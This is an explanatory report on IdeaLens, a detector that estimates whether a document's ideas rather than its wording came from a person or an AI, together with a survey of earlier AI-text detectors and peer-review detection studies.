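# IdeaLens and the detection of AI-generated ideas in scientific and other writing

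## Who wrote the words and who had the ideas

IdeaLens is a computer program that estimates whether the ideas in a document came from a person or an AI, regardless of who wrote the sentences. Eight researchers at the University of Maryland, Google DeepMind and Simon Fraser University released it in October 2026. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) present it as a complement to ordinary AI detectors, which estimate who wrote the words but don't directly show where a text's argument came from. IdeaLens covers long-form writing in general, including news articles, product reviews, short stories and academic papers.

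### The Druckenmiller op-ed

The researchers open their paper with a newspaper column. On 24 August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor and former hedge fund manager. Druckenmiller criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for using government bond purchases to hold down long-term interest rates. The column drew extra attention because the two men had once worked together under George Soros. It also contained phrases that many readers now associate with chatbots. The economist Claudia Sahm posted the result of running it through Pangram, a commercial program that judges from the text itself whether a person or an AI wrote it. According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, the result was "100 percent of this text is AI."

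"Of course I used AI", Druckenmiller told NOTUS, comparing it to using a calculator for a math problem. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. His main point was that none of this mattered: "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s editorial pages, took the same position. He said that what matters for an outside contributor is whether the piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it, and that in this case "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion." *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the paper added no note about AI to the column. Gigot then wrote his own column, which Roush (2026) excerpted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. He wrote that staff writers may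 not hand over "our ideas or prose" to a machine, but that outside contributors are different because politicians and chief executives have always hired speechwriters. He suspected that Druckenmiller's human staff had helped with earlier pieces, and concluded that "in each case the ideas were his".

In informal tests for Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Pangram was very accurate at spotting AI text, and in this case the author had confirmed using AI. That left little to dispute about whether AI wrote the words, which is the question Pangram is built for. Gigot's defence rests instead on who came up with the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues distinguish *prose provenance*, meaning whether a person or an AI wrote a document's words, from *idea provenance*, meaning whether a person or an AI came up with what the document says.

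The defence may be right, but the support for it is thin. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. What he offered was long acquaintance and Druckenmiller's decades in the markets. That is decent evidence that Druckenmiller believes what the column says. It is weaker evidence that he, and not the chatbot, came up with the particular arguments in it, since people sincerely hold plenty of opinions whose best arguments they got from somewhere else. Druckenmiller's remark about rejected suggestions doesn't settle it either: he did not say whether the suggestions he kept were about phrasing or about substance. (IdeaLens flags the column's ideas as AI-generated too, though that is a prediction from the text and no record of how he worked.)

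Editors disagree about whether it matters who wrote the words or only who had the ideas. Earlier that August, the *Financial Times* ran a column on tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann. It later appended a note, quoted by NOTUS, disclosing that AI had been used to condense a longer draft before submission and that the newspaper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. By that account, the ideas were Hausmann's and AI only shortened the text, which is close to what Gigot believed about Druckenmiller. The *Financial Times* treated this as a breach, while Gigot's newspaper accepted it as a fact of modern life. Peck (2026), in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*, wondered whether the moment marked a cultural shift toward seeing AI writing as unremarkable. If so, the shift concerned prose, because Gigot's argument still depends on the ideas being human.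 Several recent journal and conference policies on AI use also depend on where the ideas came from.

### Four combinations

Either a person or an AI can supply the ideas, and either can supply the words, which gives four cases.

| Ideas | Words | Example | Correct verdict for a prose detector | Correct verdict for an idea detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | A student plans and writes an essay without help | Human | Human |
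| AI | AI | A blogger asks a chatbot for "a restaurant review", gives no details and posts what comes back | AI | AI |
| Human | AI | An economist drafts a column and has an AI condense it | AI | Human |
| AI | Human | A writer gets a plot outline from a chatbot and writes the story alone | Human | AI |

In this report, a *prose detector* is any program, such as Pangram, that judges from the text alone whether a human or an AI wrote the prose. The team's public demo, also called IdeaLens, scores a text's ideas and prose separately, and the two results together identify one row of the table.

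When the same party supplied both the ideas and the words, the two kinds of detector should agree. Developers have trained and tested most detectors on documents like these because they are easy to collect. Human text from before ChatGPT is all over the web, and anyone can generate AI text. But a detector that does well on these documents might be picking up word choice, content, or both, and its score would look the same in each case. Only documents in which a human supplied the ideas and an AI the words, or the reverse, can show which it is.

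Machine translation readily produces text with human ideas in AI words, as does polishing, where an AI rewords a person's text while keeping its content. AI ideas in human words are much harder to study, because a person has to write from an AI's plan without seeing the AI's text. Rajendhran and colleagues found no existing collection of long documents made that way, so they had people write 50 short stories, which are the only evidence of how IdeaLens handles this case.

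The researchers count every detector's verdict as accurate when it matches the source of the *ideas*. If Pangram flags a student's own essay after an AI has polished it, they count that as an error, even though Pangram correctly detected the AI's wording. The low accuracy of prose detectors on these documents shows that they measure something different, not that they measure it badly.

Some real collaborations also do not fit the table. If a peer reviewer writes a full report on another scientist's paper and an AI polishes it, Rajendhran and colleagues label the ideas human. If the reviewer jots down notes and an AI builds the report from them, they label the ideas "mixed" and accept that neither "human" nor "AI" is the right answer. They also use "mixed" for an AI's imitation of a named author based on five of that author's passages. The researchers concede that when a person and a model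 revise each other's points over many rounds, it is unclear at what level of detail one should try to assign authorship. Druckenmiller's column could easily be such a case, since he describes taking some suggestions and throwing out many others.

### What counts as an idea

Rajendhran and colleagues define a document's ideas as "what its author decided to say", which includes its claims, the events it recounts and the way it is organised, but not the words used to say it. They take this distinction from a psychological model of writing that Linda Flower and John R. Hayes developed in the early 1980s. In that model, *planning* is deciding what to say, which produces what IdeaLens counts as ideas, and *translating* is turning the plan into sentences.

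One of the phrases in the op-ed that NOTUS thought sounded like AI was "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management." A prose detector can react to the "this wasn't X, it was Y" construction, which chatbots often use. The underlying point could be phrased in many ways: investors were right to see the enlarged bond purchases as an attempt to set prices rather than to keep trading smooth, and the policy was a mistake. The decision to make that point, and to make it near the start, is an idea in the researchers' sense, and it would remain even if all the wording changed.

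Psychologists became less sure that deciding what to say can be cleanly separated from phrasing it. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes (2012) reviewed thirty years of models of writing and explained why the current version no longer has a separate planning process. He argued that making a written plan already involves generating ideas, judging them, putting them into language and getting them down on the page. Since those activities make up the whole of writing, a separate planning process would only duplicate the rest of the model. Hayes also noted that some writers do all their planning first while others plan as they go, and he cited a suggestion by the researcher David Galbraith that dispositions a writer has never expressed can surface while putting ideas into language.

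If people partly discover what they think by composing sentences, then anyone who gives an AI "only the writing" also gives it some of the thinking. An AI that expands six bullet points into 900 words has to choose examples, transitions and emphasis that the bullet points left open. The definition behind IdeaLens can handle this because it concerns the content of the finished document, regardless of when that content arose. But the category of human ideas in AI words is less clear-cut in practice than in theory, and the less detail a person supplies, the less it fits.

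The definition is also much wider than the usual scientific one, in which an idea tends to be a hypothesis, a method or a proof, something that would earn credit for a discovery. IdeaLens works from a list of short content descriptions, and the list for Druckenmiller's column has 17 entries. The central thesis, that Washington should listen to the bond market instead of suppressing its signals, takes up only a few of them. The others, which also count as ideas, include the Treasury's announcement of 19 August, a comparison with the British bond crisis of 2022, an aside about interest-rate caps between 1942 and 1951, and the note at the bottom giving the author's job.

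By the same standard, the hypothesis of a research paper may be only one or two ideas among many. The rest would be choices such as which earlier studies to mention, how to motivate the problem, which result to put first and which weaknesses to admit. If a chemist thinks of an experiment, runs it for a year, and then gives an AI the table of results and asks it to write the paper, a good share of the "ideas", in the IdeaLens sense, are the AI's, even though the discovery is entirely the chemist's.

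The opposite case appears in the researchers' own test material, which includes a collection of papers that people wrote after an AI gave them a research idea to carry out. In the ordinary sense of the word, the idea in each of those papers is the AI's. Rajendhran and colleagues label the papers "mixed", which makes sense under their definition because the people who did the projects still had to decide much of what the papers would say. A verdict that a paper's ideas are human or AI-generated is therefore a poor guide to who made the discovery.

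### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector of either kind usually produces a number before a verdict. For IdeaLens the number is *P(AI)*, the probability it assigns to the document being AI in origin. Someone has to choose a *threshold* to turn this number into a verdict. If P(AI) is above the threshold, the detector *flags* the document as AI; otherwise it classifies the document as human.

Two rates describe how well this works. The *detection rate* is the share of truly AI documents that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of truly human documents that it flags. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 essays written by people and 100 written by an AI, with the threshold at 0.90. It flags 80 of the AI essays and 10 of the human ones:

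- detection rate = 80 / 100 = 80%
- false positive rate = 10 / 1,000 = 1%

The detector does not flag an essay with a P(AI) of 0.80, even though it rates the essay as much more likely AI than not. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would catch it. Suppose the detector now flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 50 of the 1,000 human ones, which raises the detection rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 5%. With the scores fixed, lowering the threshold can never reduce either rate, so the choice of threshold depends on whether one would rather miss AI essays or flag human ones.

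At the stricter threshold, the detector's false positive rate of 1% is the share of human essays it flagged, not the share of flags that were wrong. It flagged 90 essays, and 10 of them were human, so one flag in nine was wrong. That share is much higher than 1% because the set contained ten times as many human essays as AI ones.

Rajendhran and colleagues first decide what false positive rate they can accept, normally 1%. They then run the detector on a large set of documents labelled human and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those documents exceed. They note that a threshold means little without its false positive rate, and that this rate may differ on other text, so they measure it again on each set of human documents they test.

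The "100 percent" in Sahm's post is a share of the text, not a level of certainty. Pangram 4, the version that Rajendhran and colleagues test against, returns the fractions of a text that it classifies as AI-written, AI-assisted and human. To compare Pangram with detectors that give one probability per document, the researchers follow Pangram's technical report and count a text as AI when the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction is at least 0.5. A column classified as 40% AI-written and 30% AI-assisted would score 0.55 and count as AI, even though the other 30% was classified as human.

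## Earlier attempts to detect AI writing and AI ideas, 2019 to mid-2026

### Word probability

The first detectors relied on how a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every *token*, which may be only part of a word) and picks one, usually one of the more likely ones. People pick unlikely words more often, so if a language model calculates the probability of each word in a finished text, AI text should be more predictable than human text.

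In 2019, Sebastian Gehrmann, Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush released GLTR, a tool that helps readers judge for themselves whether a machine wrote a text. It colours each word by its rank among a language model's predictions for that position: green for the top ten, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand and purple for the rest. A page that is almost solid green looks like machine output, while human prose tends to have more red and purple.

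Other detectors reduced the same information to one number. The simplest is the average log-probability of the *n* words in a text:

L(x) = (1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Researchers often convert this to *perplexity*, exp(−L), which is higher for more surprising text. If a model gives the words of a three-word phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the perplexity is about 2.2. Swapping the last word for one with a probability of 0.001 raises it to about 17.

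Predictability alone is an unreliable sign of AI writing, because plenty of human text is predictable, such as a standard legal clause, and a chatbot can produce very surprising text if the request is odd enough. DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, addresses this by comparing a text to near-copies of itself. A second model rewrites small pieces of the text to make many variants, and the score is the log-probability of the original minus the average log-probability of the variants. Small changes usually make AI text less probable, because the model that wrote it already picked high-probability words, while changes to human text can make it more or less probable. Scoring all those variants is slow, so Fast-DetectGPT (2024) replaces them with alternative word choices that a model can supply directly.

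Binoculars, also from 2024, uses two related language models. It divides the log-perplexity of the text under the first model by a measure of how unlikely the second model's predictions for the same text are under the first. An AI-written story about a tax inspector on Neptune has unusual words, but the second model's predictions are unusual too, so the ratio stays low and Binoculars still classifies the story as AI-written.

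None of these methods needs labelled examples of human and AI text, so they are easy to set up, but they have become less effective. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested them on peer reviews of scientific papers, using reviews written by large language models (LLMs) and thresholds at which the methods flagged no human reviews in a calibration set. Fast-DetectGPT caught all the reviews that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote from a basic prompt, but only 72.1% of those written from more varied prompts by mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Binoculars fell from 51.1% to 21.6%, and plain log-probability from 97.8% to 46.0%. The scoring models were small and fairly old, so better ones might recover some of the loss.

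### Trained classifiers

The other approach is to train a neural network on many human and AI texts to tell them apart. Pangram says its first classifier splits a text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these through the network and outputs a prediction of 0 for human or 1 for AI. Pangram's *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* reported an accuracy of 99.85% and a false positive rate of 0.19% for an early version, measured on almost 2,000 documents.

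If all the human texts in the training data were restaurant reviews and all the AI texts were essays, the classifier could do well by recognising essays. Pangram therefore pairs human texts with *synthetic mirrors*, which are AI texts written to closely match them in features such as topic and length. It also searches for human texts that the classifier gets wrong and trains on those. A mirror still differs from its original in both content and wording, so the classifier can learn from either difference.

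A yes-or-no classifier also can't adequately describe a text that a person wrote and an AI edited. EditLens, a model that Pangram's researchers developed in 2025, estimates *how much* AI editing a text contains. To train it, Pangram had three commercial LLMs edit human-written news, reviews, educational articles and stories, using 303 prompts such as "Make this more descriptive". It also generated a fully AI version of each text. The training set had 60,000 examples. The researchers measured how much each edited version differed from its original, and trained EditLens to estimate that difference from the edited text alone.

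EditLens became the basis of the commercial Pangram 3 models. Version 3.1 splits a document into windows and scores each from 0 to 1 (Pangram, 2026). *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero et al., 2026) classes scores up to 0.25 as human, 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted and anything higher as AI. In May 2026, Pangram released version 3.3.2, which later supplied IdeaLens's training labels. In the company's own tests, the 3.3 model flagged 0.02% of about 63,000 pieces of English academic writing and 0.01% of about 65,000 biomedical papers, but 0.49% of poems. The developers warn that false positives are more likely in bullet-point lists, templated writing and dense equations, which matters for some scientific papers.

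*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of Pangram that was current in July 2026. It reports a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human document in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.3396%, or about one AI document in 300. It also reports an AUROC of 0.9916, which is the probability that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). These figures can't all describe the same score on the same documents, because a detector with those two error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.9966. The reported AUROC presumably comes from a harder test. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company also claims a detection rate of 98.83% across 13 "humanizers", tools that reword AI text to evade detectors.

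Outside evidence supports Pangram's claimed false positive rate better than its claimed miss rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when any flag was probably a mistake, and Pangram flagged two. It caught only 70.8% of a set of non-English AI texts. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram and two rivals, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and found that they rarely flagged human writing but sometimes missed AI text that imitated a real author.

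### Polished peer reviews

All those false positive rates are for text that people wrote without AI. But Saha and colleagues cite usage data in which nearly two-thirds of writing-related ChatGPT conversations involve changing text the user supplied. Several conferences and publishers let peer reviewers use AI this way if it only improves the language. For example, the 2025 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing allowed reviewers to use AI for paraphrasing and grammar checks but not for content.

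To find out whether a detector could enforce such a rule, Saha and colleagues collected 3,499 reviews of 1,086 computer science papers, all from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have helped. They then had LLMs produce reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human input. With the least input, the LLM got only the paper and the conference's guidelines, sometimes with general advice on reviewing. With more, it got the paper and key points from a human review, which it expanded from an average of 163 words to 679. With the most, it got a complete human review without the paper and was told to improve the grammar, flow and clarity but keep the content. The researchers discarded any of these polished reviews that were more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

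The whole collection has 50,156 reviews. On the part with newer models and varied prompts, the two commercial detectors gave these results:

| Review | Pangram 3.0 says "AI" | GPTZero says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human, no AI | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Human, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| AI, expanded from human key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| AI, from paper, guidelines and reviewing tips | 99.3% | 95.8% |
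| AI, from paper and guidelines only | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Both detectors can also return "Mixed", which the researchers counted as no accusation. Even so, about 3% of reviewers who followed the rule would have had their reviews flagged as AI. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a polishing-only policy. They note that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3% false positive rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations.

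That number is a worst case, because it assumes that every reviewer used AI to polish their review. If a third of them did, Pangram would wrongly flag about 775, which is still a lot of people to accuse of misconduct. A reviewer's risk of being wrongly accused would also depend partly on which chatbot they used. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. A conference could reduce the harm by treating a flag only as a reason to look more closely, but it would then need another way to tell whether the criticisms came from the reviewer or the AI.

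A complete ban on AI has the opposite problem. Pangram would miss most violations, since it labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human". GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "Human" and most of the rest "Mixed". *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found similar misses in scientific abstracts. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but labelled between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts fully human, depending on the field.

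Pangram flagged none of 100 human reviews as AI after the researchers accepted every suggestion from Grammarly, a writing assistant. It did flag some reviews that they had machine-translated into another language and back. GPTZero flagged 3.0% of polished human reviews before they went through a humanizer and 65.6% afterward, so a reviewer who used a humanizer to avoid a false accusation would have made one far more likely.

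Saha and colleagues found that LLMs asked to polish a review often added new points when the prompt included the paper, omitted an instruction to preserve the content, or set a word limit above the length of the draft. One reviewer had praised a paper's results but admitted to not being an expert in the area. The polished version included a claim that the experiments did not convincingly show a significant advance, and a request for more detailed ablation studies, which test a system with parts removed. Pangram classified about 20% of reviews with such accidental additions as AI.

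A score for the amount of editing can't separate these cases. Pangram counts added details, changes of tone and restructuring as moderate assistance, but a rule that allows only polishing would forbid added details and permit changes of tone. The same problem affects estimates of AI use. Pangram Labs claimed that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Saha and colleagues argue that this figure may include many reviews with real human input, since Pangram classified over 90% of the reviews built from human key points as "AI" and very few as "Mixed".

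Better detection of AI prose would not solve this, because even a perfect prose detector should flag both a review that AI thoroughly polished and one that AI invented. A detector has to use the content to tell them apart.

### Scientific ideas after repeated paraphrase

Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, tested whether detectors can recognise the content of scientific ideas by repeatedly changing the wording and checking whether the detectors still worked. They defined an idea as a proposed solution to a research problem. They took 846 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at five leading computer science conferences. An LLM extracted the research problem from the first two pages of each paper, and an LLM then proposed its own solution, which gave them a human idea and an AI idea for every problem.

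A detector could easily tell a published paper from a chatbot's answer by its format, so in stage 1 the researchers had LLMs summarise both in three paragraphs. In stages 2 to 5, LLMs repeatedly rewrote the summaries in one of four ways: an ordinary paraphrase, a version for non-experts, a very brief summary or a detailed technical explanation. The same LLM handled both the human and the AI idea at each step. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier to tell which ideas were human, keeping all versions of a given problem together in either the training set or the test set.

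They measured success by F1, which combines how much of a class a classifier finds with how often its guesses for that class are right. They averaged F1 over the human and AI classes, so guessing would score about 50. The best classifier at stage 1, BigBird, scored 92.3 when trained and tested on that stage. At stage 5 it scored 63.2. Across all the classifiers and both ways of training them, average F1 fell by 25.4 points, from about 84 to about 59, though the abstract calls this 25.4%.

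Giving the classifiers the research problem as well as the idea raised their scores by 0.72 to 2.97 points, depending on the model. That makes sense, because knowing the problem makes it easier to judge whether a solution is an obvious response. Rewriting for non-experts lowered scores the most, to 2.98 points below the overall average.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the classifiers depended heavily on surface features. Stage 1 provides good evidence for this, since even a simple statistical model scored 77 and words such as "hybrid", "adaptive" and "dynamically" pointed to an AI. But the experiment can't show that wording explains the whole decline. The researchers treat an idea as surviving paraphrase intact, but a very brief summary has to omit parts of it. For example, if the AI's proposal was distinctive because its evaluation plan was vague, and the summary left out the plan,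 the classifier lost content as well as style.

The comparison is also affected by the stage of the work. The human ideas came from finished papers, whose authors had already found out what worked, while the LLMs wrote proposals. In the researchers' sample, the human summary presents a named dataset that its authors had built from existing programs and tests, while the AI's summary includes the phrase "we plan to engage domain experts". A classifier could therefore appear to detect human ideas when it had only learned to recognise completed work.

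### Separating content from expression

*Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem more directly with HART, a collection of texts and a set of detection tasks. It divides texts into four types: human text, human drafts refined by AI, AI text that has been made more human-like, and plain AI text. The three tasks, from strictest to loosest, are to flag any AI involvement, AI content however it is expressed (level 2), and only plain AI text. Level 2 is close to the later aim of IdeaLens. The texts include student essays, introductions to scientific papers, stories and news.

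When a word-probability detector gives a text a high perplexity, the score doesn't show whether the text makes a surprising point or just words an ordinary one in a surprising way. Bao and colleagues therefore have an LLM restate the text before the detector scores it, either by listing the main points or by simplifying the text while preserving its meaning. Their example is a short story about Jane, who spots a puppy in a park, reads its collar tag and takes it home to a grateful owner. The simplified version says this in one plain sentence. If that sentence is predictable, the content probably is too.

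The simplified version worked better than the list because it kept more of the detail. The researchers gave it to Fast-DetectGPT, then combined the resulting score with the score for the original text. The AUROC for each task was:

| Text scored by Fast-DetectGPT | Any AI involvement | AI content (level 2) | Plain AI text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.778 | 0.711 | 0.862 |
| Simplified version | 0.730 | 0.798 | 0.738 |
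| Both | 0.843 | 0.855 | 0.876 |

On its own, the simplified version helped only with the task that depends on content and made the other two harder, as one would expect if it removes much of the expression. The improvement is less impressive at a fixed false positive rate. When 5% of human-content texts were wrongly flagged, the detector caught 47% of AI content using the original text, 42% using the simplified version and 59% using both. Even with both versions, it makes too many errors to be much use for accusing anyone, but the experiment did show that the content carries information about its source.

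Bao and colleagues used existing detectors without retraining them. Trained classifiers were no better at detecting AI content when given the simplified texts, and Bao and colleagues suggested that these classifiers would need further training on such input. HART also has few clean examples of AI ideas in human words. Its "humanized" texts began as AI prose, and Rajendhran and colleagues object that texts like these remain largely AI-generated after editing.

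### Peer reviews sorted by content

*CoCoNUTS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026, trains a detector on the distinction instead. Its dataset sorts 315,535 peer reviews by the source of their content. The "Human" class contains human reviews from 2022 or earlier, along with AI-translated and AI-polished versions of them. The "AI" class contains AI reviews, including ones that a different AI has paraphrased. For the "Mix" class, an LLM received a human review and parts of the reviewed paper, cut what seemed redundant and added criticisms that the reviewer had missed.

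The same families of models did the final rewording in both the "Human" and "AI" classes. Gemini, for instance, polished some human reviews and paraphrased some AI ones. A detector that recognised only Gemini's style therefore could not distinguish the two classes.

Their detector, CoCoDet, learns four tasks at once. The main one is to classify a review as "Human", "Mix" or "AI". The other three are to identify which of six production methods was used, who supplied the content and which family of models supplied the style. If Qwen3 wrote a review and Gemini polished it, the correct labels are Qwen3 for content and Gemini for style. Training on both labels is meant to teach the network to separate content from style.

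The training also penalises some mistakes more than others. CoCoDet gives each class a score *z*, and during training it must get the correct class ahead by a margin. For a human review, the requirement is:

z(Human) > z(AI) + m₁ + m₂ and z(Human) > z(Mix) + m₁

The extra margin m₂ applies only between "Human" and "AI", because confusing those two does the most harm. A reviewer would presumably much prefer a wrong verdict of "Mix" to a wrong verdict of "AI".

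CoCoDet's F1 score, averaged over the three classes, was above 98. The researchers also asked general-purpose LLMs to judge the content and ignore the style, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash with one example of each class, scored only 59.0. But CoCoDet was tested on reviews from the same models and production methods it had trained on. In a similar experiment, Saha and colleagues' own classifier wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished human reviews when it had seen every model in training. When they left one Qwen model out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.5% of the human reviews that model had polished. CoCoDet may handle unfamiliar models better than that, but its score on familiar ones can't establish this.

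Sem-Detect, which André Duarte and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also analyzes the meaning of peer reviews. A detector of reviews, unlike a detector of newspaper columns, can use the paper under review. Saha and colleagues therefore had LLMs write 45 reviews of each paper and measured how many of a new review's key points also appeared in them. A classifier based on these matches caught 98.8% of the reviews that an AI wrote from a basic prompt. It also flagged 4.4% of polished human reviews and 3.0% of untouched ones, a worse result than Pangram's. Some of these false positives may be unavoidable, since people and LLMs will make the same complaint about a paper with an obvious flaw.

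### The missing labels

By mid-2026, there was decent evidence that content could help identify AI ideas, but the training data came from simulations. HART has 32,000 texts and cost about $5,000 to build, including $2,000 for human editing and $500 for manual checks. At that rate of about 16 cents per text, a million texts would cost roughly $156,000. Texts that express AI ideas in human prose would cost far more, because people would have to do all the writing.

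Simulations also cover only the forms of collaboration that their designers think of. A real reviewer might ask a chatbot for objections, reject half of them, argue with it about another, and then have it tidy the review. Rajendhran and colleagues think detectors trained on simulated collaborations may not work on real ones, and the failures on unfamiliar models give some reason to agree.

Collecting real documents doesn't solve the problem, because a finished document rarely comes with a record of who came up with each idea. No large body of documents had labels for the source of its ideas, whereas Pangram could automatically label the source of the prose on millions of web pages.

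## How IdeaLens, released in October 2026, works

Rajendhran and colleagues had no large set of labels for ideas either, so they used Pangram's labels for prose and changed the classifier's input. During training, IdeaLens receives only an *outline* of each document, which is an ordered list of short descriptions of what the document says, and learns to predict whether Pangram labeled the document human or AI. An LLM writes the outline and gives each item a *discourse role*, which is the function of that part of the text, such as evidence, rebuttal or recommendation.

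Suppose a person's blog post about fixing a bicycle mentions a bolt that had rusted solid and a neighbour who lent a longer wrench, while a chatbot's post on the same subject advises readers to gather the right tools, work patiently and see a professional if in doubt. Pangram might label both posts correctly from the phrasing alone. A classifier that gets only outlines can't use the phrasing, so it has to learn that details like the bolt and the neighbour tend to go with the human label and all-purpose advice with the AI label.

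This works only if Pangram's labels are usually right about the ideas as well as the words, and if the outlines carry little of the original wording. Neither assumption is completely true, and the researchers' own figures give some idea of how far off each is.

Rajendhran and colleagues cite earlier studies that also changed a classifier's input to control what it learned. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues restyled training images so that a classifier could not rely on texture. In 2017, Efstathios Stamatatos masked the content words in texts so that a program for identifying authors had to rely on style. IdeaLens does the opposite of what Stamatatos did, hiding the style and keeping the content.

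### The training documents

The documents come from FineWeb, a public collection of text from web pages. The researchers selected them using WildAI, an earlier collection that records the format, topic and Pangram 3.3.2 result for FineWeb pages. They took 1,001,145 English documents of at least 500 words, since shorter texts may not contain enough ideas to judge. Each document is in one of eight formats: academic writing, creative writing, knowledge articles, news articles, nonfiction writing, personal "about" pages, personal blogs and user reviews.

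They kept only documents that Pangram classified as entirely human-written or entirely AI-written. They dropped those it classified as mixed, because AI had written only part of the text and the source of the ideas was unclear. Pangram's labels for the remaining documents are *silver labels*, meaning that another program assigned them and some are wrong.

The researchers used 842,301 of the documents for training, 56.0% of which have an AI label. They set aside 29,975 for choosing the best version of the model, 80,000 for setting the threshold and 48,869 for testing. Only 8.5% of the training documents are academic writing, and documents in that category on the open web may not be published papers.

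### From document to outline

A restaurant review and a short story have different parts, so each format has its own list of roles. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a description of each format and asked it to propose roles without seeing any examples. The model then outlined 200 documents in each format, half written by humans and half by AI, and assigned a role to every item, adding a new role only when no existing one fit. Finally, it merged duplicate roles. Any role that covered fewer than 1% of items went into "Other".

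For nonfiction, the initial 40 roles grew to 51 and then shrank to 42. For personal "about" pages, the initial 22 roles grew to 269 before merging reduced them to 62. Each role has a definition and a test for when to use it. For example, *Evidence* covers facts, records or data that support another claim, while *Illustration* covers an anecdote or analogy that clarifies a claim. IdeaLens's verdicts are almost as good without the roles.

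Two Google models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the outlines for the full collection. They were instructed to produce a list from which a competent writer could write an equivalent document. They had to paraphrase the original but keep important names, numbers, dates and quotations, and leave out stray text from the web page. Each prompt also contained six complete documents with outlines by Claude Fable 5, a stronger model from Anthropic.

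In a trial on 198 documents, every model the researchers tried covered nearly everything in Fable's outlines, but without examples the Gemini models tended to combine separate points. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote an average of 13.5 items per document, compared with Fable's 18.0, and six examples raised its average to 16.0. The researchers point out that this trial measured agreement with Fable rather than correctness. The examples also increased copying, raising the share of outline words in phrases copied from the document from 2.6% to 7.8%.

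An outline is much more detailed than a short summary. The typical nonfiction outline has 13 items of about 27 words each, or roughly 350 words, while the typical document has 928. The outline is more than a third as long as the document, which leaves room for a lot of content and some style.

To remove the copied phrases, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every outline without seeing the original document. It had to restate the meaning of each item in plain, neutral language, without adding, dropping or strengthening any claim. It could keep names, numbers, dates, technical terms and quotations. The researchers wanted two different outlines of the same document to end up in much the same words. Only 4.2% of the four-word sequences in the first outlines remained after the rewrite.

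IdeaLens uses these paraphrased outlines only in training. When it scores a new document, it uses the first outline, without the paraphrase. This input is slightly different from what it was trained on, but when the researchers scored 10,000 test documents both ways, the verdict was the same for 98.6% of them.

### Three items from the op-ed

Here are three of the 17 items in the outline of Druckenmiller's column, in shortened form, before and after the paraphrase:

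| Role | First outline | Paraphrased outline |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The market rightly saw the larger bond purchases as price management, and they were a serious policy error | Investors were right that the purchases were for controlling prices, and the government made a major misstep |
| Background | The yield caps of 1942 to 1951 show how debt management can slide into price control and financial repression | The rate ceilings of 1942 to 1951 show how handling the national debt can turn into market manipulation and capital restriction |
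| Recommendation | Keep the purchases to routine operations, accept market yields and reform entitlements gradually | Keep the purchases to routine maintenance, tolerate the rates investors demand and adjust public benefits gradually |

The first outline kept the column's phrase "price management", and the paraphrase removed it. But both versions of the item still contrast what the purchases were for with what they were not for. If chatbots make this kind of contrast more often than people do, IdeaLens can still use it. Under the researchers' definition, the contrast counts as an idea, though many readers would call it a habit of style.

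In the Background item, the paraphrase changed "financial repression" to "capital restriction", although the instructions were to keep technical terms. This loses a little content. "Financial repression" is an economist's term for policies that hold interest rates down so that governments can borrow cheaply, while "capital restriction" is vaguer and could easily mean something else.

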